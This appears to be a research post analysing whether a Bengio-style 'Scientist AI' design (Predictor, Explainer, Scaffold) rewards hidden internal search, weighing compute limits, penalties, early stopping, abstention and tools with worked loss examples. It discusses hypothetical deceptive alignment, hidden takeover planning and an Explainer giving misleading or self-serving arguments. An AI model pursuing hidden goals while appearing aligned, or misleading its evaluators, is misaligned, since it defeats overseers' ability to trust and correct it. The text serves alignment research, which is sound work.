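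The remaining factor is the shortage of computation, which discourages work that doesn't improve predictions. Planning a takeover presumably doesn't improve them, while a route-finder that answers questions about mazes does. The shortage can therefore discourage an unused plan and favour a useful search in the same network. It also favours approximations that need little computation over both. In the 2025 paper, the system comes to rely on chemistry for large molecules, although quantum physics is more general, because it doesn't have enough computation for the quantum calculations. When a rule of thumb achieves most of the possible reduction in loss, only the rest of that reduction can justify the computation a search uses.

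How strongly scarcity suppresses an agenda depends on what else the network could do with the same capacity. Suppose the best alternative use would save 0.001 bits on one query in a thousand. Removing the agenda would then lower the average loss by only a millionth of a bit, and by the rough rule for gradients, the signal might take close to a million queries to match the noise. The saving could be even smaller if the agenda mostly reused planning machinery that the network needed anyway. But this machinery ordinarily takes its objective from the query, such as the aims of the chess player whose move it has to predict. Turning it towards a lasting goal of the network's own would take extra structure, which the training objective doesn't reward. The argument depends mainly on how large that structure would be, which the loss function doesn't determine.

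Hubinger and colleagues agree that a penalty on running time should discourage learned search, since it favours heuristics worked out during training. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be an optimizer. But *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy time penalty doesn't rule out deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves as training rewards so that it can pursue a different goal later. The possible exception is meta-learning, where the task itself is to learn, and the fastest solution might still contain an optimizer. Limited computation is therefore a reason to expect less hidden planning, but it doesn't guarantee its absence.

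### What changes the reward inside the network

Moving the reasoning to the Explainer changes which abilities training rewards in the Predictor. In the example with 20 steps, the Predictor no longer has to work out the digit in one pass. Raising its reliability on each step from 99% to 99.9% cuts the expected loss from 0.44 to 0.08 bits, so the remaining reward is mainly for judging single steps well. But this holds only if training scores only the averaged forecast. The system can also return the Predictor's direct answer, and if training scores that too, working out the digit in one pass still reduces the loss by up to a full bit.

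The 2025 design trains a network to do most of the inference in advance, so that it can answer quickly at run time. The more closely these quick answers have to match the results of slow reasoning, the greater the reward for reproducing that reasoning internally. Bengio and colleagues also suggest rewarding the Explainer for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the forecast. If that means lowering the forecast's entropy, one-sided explanations could score well, while a useful result that moves a 90% forecast back to 50% would score badly. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may generate misleading or self-serving arguments, and rely on the Predictor to evaluate them neutrally.

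Giving hard deducible queries less weight reduces both the average saving and the gradient in proportion. Removing them eliminates their direct contribution, though the network may still learn the same procedure from easier queries that share it. But nothing then constrains the Predictor's answers on the removed queries to match the posterior, and some of those queries may be needed for safety. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum weight on the harm queries that the Scaffold uses, and some of these, such as whether a piece of code would damage a hospital's records, may be both deducible and hard.

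A penalty for computation acts on search more directly. In the simple model of learned search, a penalty of one bit or more for each bit of search makes the best amount of search zero, however varied the tasks. Such a penalty would require a network that can stop early, or a limit on depth. It would also violate a central requirement of the design, that the posterior minimises the objective. For example, with a penalty of 0.07 bits a step, the best forecast for the parity of 16 bits is 50%, although the posterior is 0 or 1.

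Early stopping doesn't change how much extra computation could reduce the loss, but it gives the network less time to learn that computation. A flat loss curve doesn't show that no procedure is forming, since in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments the weights made steady progress while the loss stayed level. The stopping rule also matters, because refinement loss reached its minimum later than total loss in Berta and colleagues' image experiments. Keeping the version with the lowest refinement loss would therefore give internal procedures more time to develop.

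Abstaining at deployment does not change the training reward for extra computation. The Scaffold can replace an answer with "noprediction", but only after the weights are fixed. The Predictor itself never gives that output, and training scores the Predictor's probability. Abstention would change the reward only if it were an option during training. Suppose the network could abstain on any query for a fixed loss of 0.2 bits. Working out the answer to a 50/50 question would then save 0.2 bits instead of 1, but the network would stop reporting its probabilities wherever abstaining had a lower expected loss.

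The design also forbids the Predictor from carrying memory between queries. This makes plans that span several queries harder, but it doesn't limit a search that starts and finishes within a single forward pass.

### When a tool settles the question

Bengio and colleagues allow the system to use tools if the results reach the Predictor only as part of its input. Suppose the queries ask whether random twelve-digit numbers are prime. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 3.7% each time, an internal primality test could reduce its average log loss by 0.229 bits per query.

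Now suppose that a program tests each number first and adds its result to the input, in training as well as at deployment. The Predictor only has to read the result. It says 100% for primes and 0% for the rest, and the loss is zero. Let T be the program's result and Z anything that the network might compute about the number. Since T determines the answer Y,

I(Y;Z|T) = 0,

so no internal calculation can save anything further. Forecast minus outcome is zero on every query, and the gradient towards an internal primality test is therefore zero as well.

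If the tool is imperfect, or present only some of the time, part of the saving remains:

| Tool result during training | Saving left for an internal test, averaged over all queries |
|---|---|
| None | 0.229 bits |
| Correct on every query | 0 |
| Wrong for 1% of primes and 1% of composites | 0.039 bits |
| Correct, but missing from a random 10% of queries | 0.023 bits |
| Supplied only at deployment | 0.229 bits |

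When the result is missing from 10% of queries, detecting the gradient towards an internal test takes roughly ten times as many training queries. The last row is like abstention because a tool added after training doesn't change what the network has already learned to compute.

The tool moves the computation into a program that people can read and test, but doesn't reduce it. Something still has to decide which program to run, and if a learned component does this, that component is rewarded for information gain. Bengio and colleagues say its success should be defined as lowering J, not as having any effect on the world. Primality is an unusually convenient case because it has a fast, exact test. No comparable program can tell whether releasing an answer will lead someone to cause harm, so on such queries the network is still rewarded for working out the answer internally.
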